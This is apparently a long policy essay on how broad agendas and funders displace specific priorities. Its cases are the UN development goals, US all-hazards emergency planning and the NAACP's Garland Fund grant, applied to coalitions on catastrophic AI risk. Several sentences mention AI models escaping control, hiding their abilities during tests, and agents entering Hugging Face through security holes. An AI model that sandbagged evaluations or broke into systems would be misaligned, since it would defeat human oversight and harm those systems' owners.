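In *Change of pace*, McArthur and Rasmussen (2018) compared trends before and after the first goals. They counted the countries whose progress sped up after 2000, tested whether average rates of progress had changed more than chance would explain, and estimated how many lives the faster progress had saved or improved.

The last calculation compares the actual outcome with what would have happened had the old trend continued. In an invented country, 150 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five in 2000. If the rate kept falling by 1 per cent a year, as it had before, it would reach 129 by 2015, but if it fell by 4 per cent a year instead, it would reach about 81. For every million births at the 2015 rates, the faster decline means roughly 48,000 fewer deaths.

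Progress sped up in low-income countries and sub-Saharan Africa on most of the indicators McArthur and Rasmussen examined, and these countries accounted for much of the world's acceleration. Middle-income countries typically made larger total gains, according to a summary of the findings republished by Giving Compass, a website for donors. Both can be true because a country that was already improving quickly can gain a great deal without speeding up.

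Supporters of a short list would hope to see this pattern, since the goals were aimed mainly at the poorest countries. But it doesn't show that the goals caused the acceleration. Economic growth or cheaper medicines could have had the same effect, and we can't observe what would have happened without the goals. The 2017 version of *Change of Pace* warns that cause and effect are hard to discern. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the list's length. Eight goals might have worked because they were few, because they were easy to measure, or because donors liked and funded them.

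### What governments did with the second list

In 2022 a team of 61 scholars published an assessment of more than 3,000 studies of the new goals' political effects. They looked for changes in how governments and others talk, in laws and policies, and in institutions. They found that governments, companies and cities widely cited the goals, and that 176 countries had presented reviews of their progress to the UN. Some had set up new offices to coordinate the work. But the team found little evidence that governments had moved substantial money to meet the goals, either at home or in foreign aid, and changes in law were rare.

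Governments tended to choose the goals that supported what they already wanted to do. Paraguay's national plan for 2030 dates from 2014, a year before the UN adopted the goals, and the government never merged the two. Both rich and poor countries mostly put social and economic goals ahead of environmental ones, in line with their older development policies.

Forestier and Kim (2020), in *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, analysed the progress reviews of 19 countries and concluded that governments which had agreed to treat all the goals as equally important seemed to favour some of them. GLOBALGOALS, the research project they worked with, calls the result a "de facto goal hierarchy" in *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020). Governments write these reviews themselves, so the reviews are better evidence of what a government wants to display than of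 what it spends.

The UN still declines to rank the goals. Its *Note to the reader* (2026) says the choice of indicators in its latest report implies no priorities, because "all goals and targets are equally important". That was probably the only position 193 governments could accept. But a finance ministry can't fund 169 targets equally, so somebody has to rank them later, usually within each country and without the publicity of the UN negotiations.

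A count by the UN's advisory Committee for Development Policy gives a rough idea of which subjects governments leave out. Its *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* covers 45 countries.

| Goal | Reviews that addressed it, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Health | 44 |
| Education | 44 |
| Gender equality | 44 |
| Peace, justice and institutions | 44 |
| Poverty | 42 |
| Inequality | 40 |
| Climate | 39 |
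| Sustainable consumption | 37 |
| Oceans | 33 |

The differences are small, and landlocked countries have an obvious reason not to report on oceans. But the table doesn't suggest that new priorities displaced old ones. Almost every country still reported on health, education and gender equality, which were all on the first list. Countries reported least often on sustainable consumption and oceans, whose supporters had fought hard for separate goals. The new goal on peace and institutions is an exception, since countries reported on it as often as on health even though several governments had opposed including it.

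### Whether health lost anything

Health should show the effects of dilution more clearly than most subjects because it went from three goals to one. The results so far are mixed, but they do not clearly suggest neglect. By 2024, 134 countries had met the target on deaths of children under five, and the United Nations (2026) expects six more to do so by 2030. New HIV infections fell by 30 per cent between 2015 and 2024 (News On AIR, *Only 36% of global SDG targets on track, says UN report*, 2026). Programmes that began under the first goals may have contributed to these gains.

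Falling death rates don't show that health kept its funding either, because a clinic built in 2012 can go on saving children after its donor has left. But the goals have no budgets of their own, so health did not automatically lose money when it lost two headings. If governments seldom moved money to match the new list, as the 61 scholars found, they probably didn't move much out of health because of it.

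A fall in aid for health would be evidence against the longer list of goals if health lost more than other kinds of aid, or if its funding began to fall soon after 2015 and before donors made general cuts. A fall in every sector at once would more likely reflect donors' finances or politics than the number of goals.

### The list, the pandemic and the money

Progress towards the seventeen goals is poor. The UN has enough data to judge trends for 139 of the 169 targets. In 2026, 36 per cent of these were on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent were moving too slowly and 15 per cent had fallen below their 2015 level, according to the United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push*. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN-backed research body that had wanted only ten goals in 2014, is more pessimistic. It expects the world to meet only 16 per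 cent of targets by the deadline, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

These UN figures measure whether countries are improving fast enough to hit targets that are often absolute, such as ending poverty everywhere, while McArthur and Rasmussen measured whether countries improved faster than before. A country can improve faster than ever and still miss an absolute target, so comparing these figures with the acceleration after 2000 doesn't show that the extra goals slowed progress.

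Much else has gone wrong since 2015. The UN's *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026) blames escalating conflicts, slow economic growth, climate change, rising debt and declining official aid. The pandemic closed schools and clinics, and the United States now actively opposes the goals. Money that governments promised hasn't arrived, and the Secretary-General warns that this could put many targets out of reach, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's SDG Progress Report Urges Building on Proven Successes* (2026). The UN has some interest in blaming events and donors rather than its own list. Still, a crowded list is more likely to slow progress than reverse it, so wars, debt and disease probably did more to push some targets below their 2015 level.

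The political studies help to separate the effects of the list from those of some of these shocks. The 61 scholars covered work published up to April 2021, most of which described earlier years, and they say their results don't account for the pandemic. So neither the pandemic nor the aid cuts of the past two years can explain why they found so little change in budgets and laws. This suggests that the second list was weak from the beginning. The evidence shows that the 17 goals had little effect on governments, but it doesn't show that the nine extra goals diluted the effort by taking money or attention away from the original subjects. Eight non-binding goals might have been just as easy to ignore after 2015.

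The longer list has improved measurement. In 2016 the UN had data for about half the indicators, and now it has some for nearly all. Many of the newer goals were hard to measure at first, which would have put them at a disadvantage under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Better data could reduce that disadvantage, although an indicator with figures from only a few countries may not help ministers elsewhere.

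### What other coalitions can expect

Any coalition that decides by consensus should recognise the bargaining in New York. Members will want their own heading, partly because they have seen what happens to subjects that share one. They will agree that the list is too long but object to each proposed cut. An AI coalition that invites unions, child-safety groups and development ministries to write a common programme should expect it to be long, even if everyone involved is reasonable. If the coalition then calls all its aims equally important, its staff or its funders will decide which ones come first.

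The UN case is less useful for explaining how a founding priority disappears. Health and poverty went into the negotiations with nearly universal support, and no government would have gained from removing them. Catastrophic AI risk has a much smaller constituency. The UN group's mandate also required it to remain committed to the earlier goals, while the AI summit hosts had no such instruction. If the summits had followed the UN's pattern, the New Delhi declaration would have had a section on frontier risk among many others. It had none, so a longer agenda alone does not explain the omission.

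The UN's size also mattered, because it could hardly tell a member state that its problem was off topic, and it had a year and a half to hear about every member's problems. A private coalition can choose its members and leave some subjects to organizations that already work on them. Several governments tried to do the latter with climate change at the UN, arguing that a climate goal would duplicate or endanger the separate UN climate talks, but they lost and climate change became Goal 13.

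## When a general category absorbs a specific threat: all-hazards planning

A threat can lose its place on an agenda even when a broader heading still covers it. The phrase "potential security aspects" in the New Delhi declaration could include an AI system escaping human control, but nobody has to work on that specifically. Supporters of a separate UN goal for oceans had much the same complaint about putting oceans under one heading with the rest of the environment.

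Emergency planners have argued for half a century about folding specific threats into a general category. Most favour an all-hazards approach, which relies on capabilities common to many threats instead of a separate plan for each. In the United States, one threat has twice taken most of the attention under this label, and the president is now trying to abandon the approach.

### Why planners share capabilities

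The committee in the valley with the old dam needs a siren, a list of villagers who can't walk far and a hall where people can sleep, whether the dam bursts, the road embankment slips or the woods catch fire. Separate sirens would cost more, and people woken at night would have to remember what each one meant. Shared equipment also gets more use. If the committee opens the hall after every minor flood, its volunteers will know where the blankets are when something worse happens.

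Real emergencies overlap in the same way. An expert told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that responders at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 combined familiar routines for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) also reports that officials who worked through 15 imagined disasters found that about 80 per cent of the necessary tasks were the same in all of them.

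*A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026), from ASPR, the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies, describes a more recent case. In 2026 a typhoon flooded one of the two dialysis centres on the Pacific island of Saipan, where kidney patients could die if they went five days without treatment. The other centre took the patients in, then lost its own power. ASPR's regional coordinators worked with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and army engineers to get that centre one of the island's few generators, and every patient survived. The coordinators had not rehearsed this exact problem, but they had held cyclone exercises in the region and knew whom to call. ASPR is praising its own staff while it wants Congress to renew the law behind their work. Still, finding power and moving patients would matter just as much after a cyberattack.

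### From civil defence to Homeland Security

American all-hazards planning grew out of preparations for nuclear war. In the early 1970s the federal government began to let states and towns use civil defence staff and equipment for floods and tornadoes too, a policy known as dual use. Local officials liked it because they had often dealt with floods but never with a missile attack. But they still had to deal with many federal agencies, and state governors pressed for a single one. President Carter created FEMA in 1979 by merging disaster programmes with civil defence.

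FEMA was responsible for every hazard, but the attention it gave each one changed over time. In the 1980s it put much of its effort into nuclear war, including plans to keep the government running after an attack. Its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 led some politicians to call for its abolition. Under President Clinton, it shifted its focus towards natural disasters.

After the attacks of 2001, priorities shifted again. In 2003 FEMA lost its independence and became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, where a different office awarded most grants for local preparations. President Bush told the department to take an all-hazards approach, with special emphasis on terrorism.

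GAO's auditors looked at what those two instructions meant in practice. The department's new response plan and command system suited any emergency, and the command system drew on one that Californian firefighters had used for wildfires. But most of the grant money was for terrorism. In the 2005 fiscal year Congress gave almost $2.4bn, or roughly 71 per cent, to three programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism and about $960m to all-hazards programmes. The two largest terrorism programmes had grown from about $130m in 2001 to almost $2bn. Funding for all-hazards grants had also increased, but more slowly, so their share of the total fell.

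The auditors also went through the 36 capabilities that the department wanted police, fire and medical services to have.

| Type of work | Capabilities for terrorism only | Capabilities for all hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Communications and planning | 0 | 2 |
| Prevention | 5 | 0 |
| Protection | 1 | 4 |
| Response | 0 | 21 |
| Recovery | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 30 |

If 30 of the 36 capabilities help in any emergency, money labelled for terrorism can buy a good deal of flood preparedness. State and local officials told GAO's auditors that they used most of what they received for both purposes, partly to stop it "rotting on the shelf". So preparations were probably less tilted toward terrorism than the budget labels suggest. But 31 of the 39 local departments that answered a question about federal training, exercises and grants disagreed that these had an all-hazards focus. GAO did not choose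 the departments at random, so their answers don't show what most American firefighters thought.

Of the 15 imagined disasters behind the list of capabilities, 12 were terrorist attacks. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and a flu pandemic. None was a flood, the country's most frequent natural disaster. Officials explained that they had long experience of natural disasters, and that terrorism was too uncertain to rank the scenarios by probability, so they had focused on consequences. Advocates of work on catastrophic AI risk often make a similar argument. Some local officials and experts objected that the scenarios did not seem very plausible and that nobody had compared the risks, and AI risk advocates usually hear the same objections.

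Under all-hazards planning, terrorism gained priority at the expense of more ordinary hazards. This was the opposite of what happened at the AI summits, where more ordinary concerns displaced an extreme threat. The all-hazards label in principle favoured neither kind of threat, and the balance seems to have depended on who had the most political support, which in 2005 was the people worried about terrorism. It would be hard to call this capture, because Congress had openly written the emphasis on terrorism into the grant laws.

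### What the Katrina inquiries found

GAO released its report on 11 August 2005, 18 days before Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast. A few weeks after the storm, Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that the auditors' interviews might have predicted the federal response.

The official inquiries of 2006 also found other causes. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a House committee, described years of warnings from emergency managers that FEMA was becoming less ready. Many of the managers blamed the loss of experienced staff and the decision to move preparedness work out of the agency. *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, the report of a Senate committee, concluded that officials had neglected long-standing warnings, made poor decisions around the time of the storm and failed to lead. Michael Brown, who had run FEMA, told senators that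 natural disasters had become the "stepchild" of the Department of Homeland Security. He had good reason to blame others, but his complaint matches what local departments had told GAO before the storm.

The emphasis on terrorism can't explain everything that went wrong. Many of the capabilities on the department's list, such as evacuation, shelter, and search and rescue, are useful in a hurricane, so extra money for them should have helped New Orleans. The city also lacked a finished plan for this kind of disaster. In 2004 officials had rehearsed their response to a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans, but they were still working on the resulting plans when Katrina arrived. Better general capabilities and a completed specific plan would probably both have saved lives.

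In October 2006, Congress kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but gave most preparedness work back to FEMA. It also required the department to maintain FEMA as a distinct agency. This is a form of ring-fencing, which means reserving money, staff or agenda time for one purpose so that nobody can move it to another.

### What a generic plan leaves out

Suppose the valley's plan is for everyone to gather in the hall, which stands beside the river below the dam. This works in a fire, but a dam burst would drown the people who followed the plan. Under the plan, nobody has the job of inspecting the dam either, because an inspection doesn't help with any other emergency.

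A shared capability may also fail when everyone needs it at once. Suppose ten towns have ten ambulances each and agree to help one another. A town with a serious fire can then call on 100 ambulances. In a pandemic that reaches all ten towns, the agreement adds almost nothing, because each town needs its own ambulances and can't use those whose drivers are ill.

GAO's interviews contain some evidence of this problem. After four years of grants mostly aimed at terrorism, 12 departments still named radiological and biological attacks among the emergencies they were least prepared for. The auditors noted that such attacks may require many more capabilities at once, and that towns would have to get some of them from regional, federal or private sources. A list that shows a bomb and a tornado require the same capabilities may not show how much of each capability would be enough.

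*Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) examines hazards that could grow into global catastrophes. These tend to affect several systems at once and bypass established responses. The paper draws on a literature review, an expert survey and consultations. It identifies climate change and AI as key factors and concludes that current systems are poorly equipped for the worst cases. These findings are expert judgement, since there is no record of global catastrophes against which to measure emergency plans.

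### A broad test and a short list in health

Health officials faced the same choice at almost the same time. Countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization under the International Health Regulations, which until 2005 required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, was not on the list.

In 2005 governments instead adopted a broad test that applies whatever the cause of an event, so it can include chemical leaks. A government must ask whether the event is serious, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, and could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, it must notify the organization within 24 hours.

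But the same governments did not trust the test completely. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new type of human influenza, whatever the other answers are. An official who wants to protect the tourist season may persuade himself that an outbreak is nothing unusual, but he will have more trouble justifying a failure to report a disease that the rules name. In 2024 governments also agreed to add a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the general one.

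The United States built a similar mixture. Its national stockpile of medicines began mainly as a defence against chemical and biological terrorism. The stockpile's managers started to widen its purpose after the attacks of 2001, and Congress extended it to other public health emergencies in 2002. According to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 then combined many separate reforms and put a single senior official in charge of federal medical preparedness.

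Specific threats kept their own procedures within this general system. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes how a committee of federal agencies chooses which vaccines, drugs and tests the country needs. Homeland Security works with intelligence agencies to assess deliberate threats, while health specialists consider where a new germ might emerge. The committee designates the most dangerous possibilities as "priority threats". The National Institutes of Health then pays for early research, a separate authority helps companies develop products, and the Food and Drug Administration checks that they are safe and effective. ASPR says the committee's mission concerns highly unlikely events. Planners who bought only what helps in most emergencies would never order an anthrax vaccine, which is useless in a disaster such as a typhoon.

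The budget also has separate lines, which Fleetwood (2026) quotes from the 2026 spending law in *Trump Finances the Next Pandemic with $5.5 Billion Tax Dollars*. He opposes the spending and calls influenza a "purported virus", so he is a poor guide to public health, and the law itself is a better source for the exact sums.

| Budget line, 2026 fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Medical countermeasures for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | $3,208m, of which $308m is for pandemic influenza |
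| Public health preparedness at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | $913m |
| ASPR operations, preparedness and emergency response | $485m |

If these figures are right, about 70 per cent of the money in the three lines is for products against particular kinds of threat. Here the general category did not absorb the specific threats it covered, probably because those threats had their own budget and committee, and companies with something to sell.

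The core authorities of the Act behind these programmes expired in 2023, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). On 24 November 2026, Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to renew them. They say the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and suppliers, although Congress has continued to fund the programmes. The shared side of the system also needs advocates. EIN Presswire's *AHA urges Congress to reauthorize preparedness program* reports that the American Hospital Association asked in February for more money to help hospitals prepare for emergencies in general.

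### Applying the approach to global catastrophes

Researchers who study global catastrophes tend to face the opposite problem from emergency planners. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think-tank, introduces the report *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* with the complaint that governments often deal with such risks one at a time and so miss measures that would reduce several together. The report (Sepasspour, 2023) recommends that research groups and funders give dedicated support to cross-risk policy and study the conditions that cause or worsen these risks. *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (Sepasspour, 2023) names geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological progress as common drivers of apparently unrelated dangers.

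This is a reasonable way to look for neglected policies. An agreement that eased rivalry between the United States and China might lower the risk of both nuclear war and a reckless AI race. But the broader a driver is, the harder it is to put anyone in charge of it, and no finance minister will slow economic growth to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Cross-risk work would also need dedicated support. If funders took that support from the few people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, the general approach would displace work on the specific threat, as its critics fear.

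Congress tried to address both the general category and specific threats when it required a federal assessment of catastrophic risk in 2022. The law defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm human civilization or set it back on a global scale, according to the American Enterprise Institute. It also named six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. FEMA's administrator helped coordinate the assessment, according to the abstract of the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*. Because the law named AI, officials could not decide that their work on cyberattacks already covered it.

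*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (RAND, 2024), produced for the Department of Homeland Security, found that overall catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, though not from asteroids or supervolcanoes. Several of the risks shared factors, including advancing technology and immature, uncoordinated governance. But the researchers thought governments should fit their methods to each hazard, because the six differ in how far their effects would reach and how good the evidence about them is. Volcanologists can look for traces of past eruptions, but there is no record of past losses of control over advanced AI. An assessment is also much easier to produce than a programme, and this one does not necessarily express the department's policy.

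### Trump's order against all-hazards planning

On 18 March 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to review federal preparedness policy. The order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), directs them to "move away from an all-hazards approach" in preparedness and response, and to replace it with a "risk-informed approach" for critical infrastructure. It defines neither term. The two approaches are largely compatible, since GAO had recommended in 2005 that the department use risk to decide how to spend money within an all-hazards programme.

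Trump's executive order gave his advisers 90 days to publish a resilience strategy and 240 days to review preparedness policies and coordinate a National Risk Register. The register would quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and guide federal budgets. Unintended damage from a misaligned AI system does not fit easily into either category. The order did not itself move any duties or costs to state and local governments, according to *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness* from NACo, which represents county governments.

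The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* in June 2026, about a year late. In it, the administration declares that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and criticizes it as a "one-size-fits-all" way to manage isolated emergencies. The administration wants states to pay for routine disasters while the federal government concentrates on events that no state can manage alone. Catastrophic AI risk would seem an obvious candidate for federal attention, since a single state can't do much about a rogue model.

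However, the strategy also calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", clear performance metrics and returns on investment. It mentions AI twice, both times as a technology to promote. Anne Bouverot, who ran the Paris summit, thought catastrophic AI risks were science fiction. An official who agreed with her could use the language about speculative scenarios to leave those risks out of the risk register, while one who took them seriously could cite the passage on events beyond any state's means to include them.

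A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Better ambulances would save ten lives in a flood that happens every five years, an average of two lives a year. The other programme would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If that chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, the second programme saves an average of five lives a year and is the better choice. If it is 1 in a million, the programme saves an average of half a life a year, and the ambulances are better. Experience is unlikely to show which estimate is right, because years without a disaster are weak evidence about rare disasters. A government that ranks risks by number therefore needs specialists who can defend the estimate, and a rule for what to do when they can't agree.

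FEMA has had a difficult time since the order. Brown (2026) reported in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that the agency was rebuilding by September 2026 after a year of upheaval, but states still didn't know how much disaster aid to expect. The council Trump set up to review the agency finished its work in May. EIN Presswire's *FEMA Review Council Releases Final Report* quotes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, describing FEMA as "not the first responder" but a "force multiplier" for state and local governments.

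In late September, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as the "strategic coordination of emergency services" to keep people and property safe and essential work going. Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, reports that the change took effect immediately. The new definition omits prevention and recovery, but it still doesn't name a specific hazard. Eighteen months after the order, FEMA still defined its work by functions that apply to many threats, and two months later Trahan and Dunn put "All-Hazards" in the title of their bill. It is too early to tell whether the turn against all-hazards planning will change what the government buys or mainly the terms it uses.

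### Which functions to share

Emergency planners and health officials have found that some work is much easier to share than the rest.

| Function | Suggested arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, command and public information | Shared | Nearly every emergency needs them, and frequent use keeps staff in practice |
| Medical surge, shelter and emergency power | Shared, but tested against the worst case | Mutual aid fails when everyone needs help at once |
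| Recovery | Shared | People need homes, power and transport again whatever the cause |
| Estimating the threat | Separate specialists using a common scale | The evidence differs, but budgets require comparison |
| Prevention | A separate owner | Measures that stop one threat seldom stop another |
| Special countermeasures | A separate owner and budget | They may have no everyday use |

An owner here means a named office or person that has the money and authority to act and that others can blame if nothing happens. A title alone is not enough. In 2003, for example, FEMA kept its name and its place in every disaster plan, but another office controlled most of the preparedness grants.

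Existing emergency agencies could deal with many of the effects of a survivable AI catastrophe. They know how to restore power and find hospital beds, and can do so without understanding how a model works. An ordinary cybersecurity team could have closed the security holes that OpenAI's agents used to enter Hugging Face. But such a team can't judge whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, or decide when a developer should stop training it. Those jobs need specialists and someone with authority over the developer.

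A wider AI coalition could divide its work along similar lines. Its members can share a press office, legal advice and contacts in parliament. They might also share a system for reporting AI incidents, as long as someone checks the reports for signs of deception or loss of control as well as for faulty products. Work on dangerous capabilities and on the conditions for stopping development should have its own lead and budget.

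The case for a separate owner is strongest if a loss of control could be permanent. Almost everything would then depend on prevention, and none of the five prevention capabilities on GAO's list served all hazards. Response and recovery account for 24 of the 30 capabilities that did, and they would be of little use after a loss that nobody could reverse.

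## How money changes what a coalition works on

A separate budget protects work on a specific threat only while its funders agree to it. In the valley example, the haulage firm only had to hint at what it wanted, and the committee went along while still believing that the dam was more dangerous. Money often changes priorities more slowly, and by the end the members may sincerely prefer to work on the road.

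### From a grant to a change of mind

The process starts with resource asymmetry, a large difference between partners in money, staff, expertise or access. Suppose the haulage firm pays 60 per cent of the committee's costs. The committee depends on the firm's manager, and can't easily ignore his hints, unless it could find other donors within a few months. Ten donors who each paid a tenth of the costs would give the committee the same income and much more independence, unless they all took advice from the same person.

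The committee then begins to anticipate what the firm wants. When the secretary writes the following year's application, she puts the road first, though nobody has asked her to, because the firm liked that part last time and didn't comment on the dam. The firm renews its grant, and the committee hires a competent, honest road engineer, who soon finds several weak embankments. Nobody is paying a dam engineer to look for cracks. After five years of detailed reports on the road and none on the dam, the members conclude that the road is the greater danger.

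By then, Bachrach and Baratz's test for power no longer detects anything, because it requires a conflict and the members now want what the firm wants. An investigator who interviewed the committee in the sixth year would find its members content, so most of the useful evidence comes from earlier years.

| Step | What happens | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | One partner pays for work the coalition couldn't otherwise afford | Accounts, reserves, the largest funder's share of income |
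| Anticipation | Staff propose what they expect the funder to accept | Successive drafts, letters, subjects that vanish before anyone refuses them |
| Hiring | The coalition recruits specialists for the funded work | Job advertisements, staff lists, posts left empty |
| Sincere change | Members come to believe in the new priority | Minutes, and what members keep doing after the money stops |

A grant for one purpose doesn't have to take anything from another. The legal historian John Fabian Witt (2025) illustrates this with a pie crust in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*. If flour gets cheaper, a cook who needs flour and butter in a fixed ratio will spend the savings on both and make more pie. Similarly, a group that splits 100 units of its own money equally between a dam and a road, then receives 40 for the road, can move 20 of its own from the road to the dam and spend 70 on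 each. Witt adds that if the cooks disagree about the recipe, cheap flour may help one side win.

A restricted grant can also have the opposite effect and draw unrestricted money into the funder's project. Suppose the funder wants a new project and pays only 40 of the 80 units it costs. The group has to cover the other 40 from its 100 units of unrestricted money, which leaves 60 for everything it did before.

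### The NAACP's campaign and the Garland Fund's grant

The NAACP, the American civil rights organization, began a large campaign against lynching and mob violence in 1916. It investigated killings, persuaded two presidents to condemn them and got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, though it died in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled for Black men whom an Arkansas court had condemned to death in a trial dominated by a mob. Yet most people now associate the NAACP's lawyers with schools because of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation.

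In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that a funder brought about this change, a process she calls "movement capture". The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, usually known as the Garland Fund after Charles Garland, who had refused a million-dollar inheritance on principle. Roger Baldwin of the American Civil Liberties Union persuaded him to accept the money and give it to a board of radicals, who mainly wanted to help organized labour. James Weldon Johnson, one of the NAACP's leaders, was the only African American on the board.

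The NAACP was poor enough to be dependent on a large donor. Most of its money came from members, and before the Garland Fund, no foundation or individual had given it as much as $1,000. But the Fund's first grant, in 1922, paid for newspaper advertisements against lynching that the NAACP already wanted to run. Garland had told the Fund's directors not to use grants to control anyone's policy.

In May 1929 the directors abandoned that restraint. Their money was dwindling and the lawyer Morris Ernst complained that hardly any project excited them. They stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that board members or committees sponsored. Francis thinks earlier historians missed the importance of this decision. She traces what happened to the two subjects in successive plans:

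| Date | Plan | Racial violence | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Johnson's advice to the Fund | First and second of five recommendations | Last of the five |
| October 1929 | A campaign costing about $300,000 | $10,000, the smallest item in the budget | One of four main subjects |
| May 1930 | A campaign costing $100,000 | Two brief references in 19 pages | One of four subjects |
| 1933 | A reduced plan for $20,000 | None | One of two subjects |
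| 1934 | A plan for the $10,000 approved | None | The only subject |

Her most striking evidence is a set of letters from March 1930. Ernst scolded Walter White of the NAACP for being slow with cost estimates. White told Johnson that the Fund already had them. Johnson advised him to find out what Ernst wanted, and guessed that it was the "legalistic" plans, "but you ought to make ours". White then told Ernst that he could have what he wanted if he would say specifically what it was. Two weeks later White sent him a memorandum "drafted along the lines which you suggested" and said he had no pride of authorship.

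This is about as clear a written example of anticipation as one could find. But the passages Francis quotes are about costs and legal plans, and none mentions lynching or schools. They show White giving way and resenting it, but not that he had argued for an anti-lynching campaign and lost. Francis also cites a list White had sent Johnson that January, with *Moore* at the top and nothing about education. She reads the omission as a quiet protest. However, Johnson had asked him what the NAACP was doing for Black labour, so White had little reason to include schools. *Moore* did belong on the list, since the case arose from an attack on Black sharecroppers who were forming a union.

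Francis also read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and coded what the board discussed. The board discussed racial violence more than labour, education or voting every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply. The timing fits her argument, but any board with a new grant for school lawsuits would spend more of its meetings on schools, so the minutes alone can't show how much other work the NAACP gave up. Francis acknowledges that the NAACP kept pressing for an anti-lynching law. That campaign had targeted all three branches of government but narrowed to Congress, while most of the organization's resources went to its work on schools.

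The NAACP then used the grant to hire Nathan Margold, a white lawyer recommended by Felix Frankfurter's circle, who devoted most of his report to schools. He proposed attacking segregation itself rather than suing one district after another for equal spending, because officials would evade each ruling and the lawsuits would never end. The Depression then depleted the Fund's investments. Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, reports that barely $30,000 of the promised $100,000 arrived. White protested when the committee dropped other subjects to save money. In 1934 the NAACP's new full-time lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that $10,000 would not cover both schools and transport, and chose schools.

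The Fund closed in 1941, but the NAACP's lawyers kept pursuing school cases for another 13 years, until they won *Brown*. They can't have been doing so to please the Fund. Their persistence is consistent with the last step, a sincere change of view, but also with their having thought all along that schools were a good target.

### Other readings of the grant

Mark Tushnet (1987) drew on the NAACP's own documents for *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education, 1925-1950*. He credits the campaign's success to its staff's dedication and skill, especially that of White, Houston and Thurgood Marshall. Francis says that Tushnet and others trace the turn to education to a memorandum by White and a study of school spending by W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine. She replies that White wrote the memorandum to suit Ernst, and that the Fund's final plan left out Du Bois's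 magazine. The two accounts overlap less than they seem to, because the staff's talent can explain why the campaign succeeded without explaining why the NAACP chose it.

Accounts also differ on what the NAACP neglected. Goluboff (2025), in *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center of the American story*, recalls that her earlier book used Margold's report mainly as evidence that the NAACP took relatively little interest in Black workers. On that reading, the NAACP neglected labour, the issue the Fund cared about most.

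Witt used to argue that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund, rather than the other way around. There is a good case for this. Many of the directors distrusted the courts, which had jailed their friends and broken strikes. They wanted to build unions, but a decade of grants for strikes and organizing had mostly failed. Du Bois and Johnson presented Black education to them as a labour project. Johnson told the Fund that better schools would bring Black workers into industry, and later pointed out that 12 million Black Americans were the country's largest group of unorganized workers. Ernst and Johnson argued that money for the labour movement would be wasted until America dealt with race. Baldwin, the Fund's dominant figure, opposed the grant, and it passed by six votes to five. If the directors had simply funded the work they liked best, they would probably have funded more union organizing.

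But the NAACP's leaders could have talked the directors out of unions and still had to give up their own first choice, because the directors wouldn't pay for it. Witt now describes the relationship as "neither capture nor cooptation, but instead mutual remaking", and finds the transformation of both sides more interesting than who co-opted whom. That focus suits a historian of the whole period, but a coalition afraid of losing its founding priority will still want to know who gave up more, since two partners can remake each other very unequally.

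According to Witt, the Fund had almost no paid staff, so it relied on committees of directors and volunteer advisers, who had near-absolute control over grants in their fields. More and more money went to projects that insiders sponsored. Johnson sat on the relevant committee, which gave the NAACP a voice before the Fund made decisions. But when the two organizations set up a joint committee to supervise the grant, the Fund had three members and the NAACP had two.

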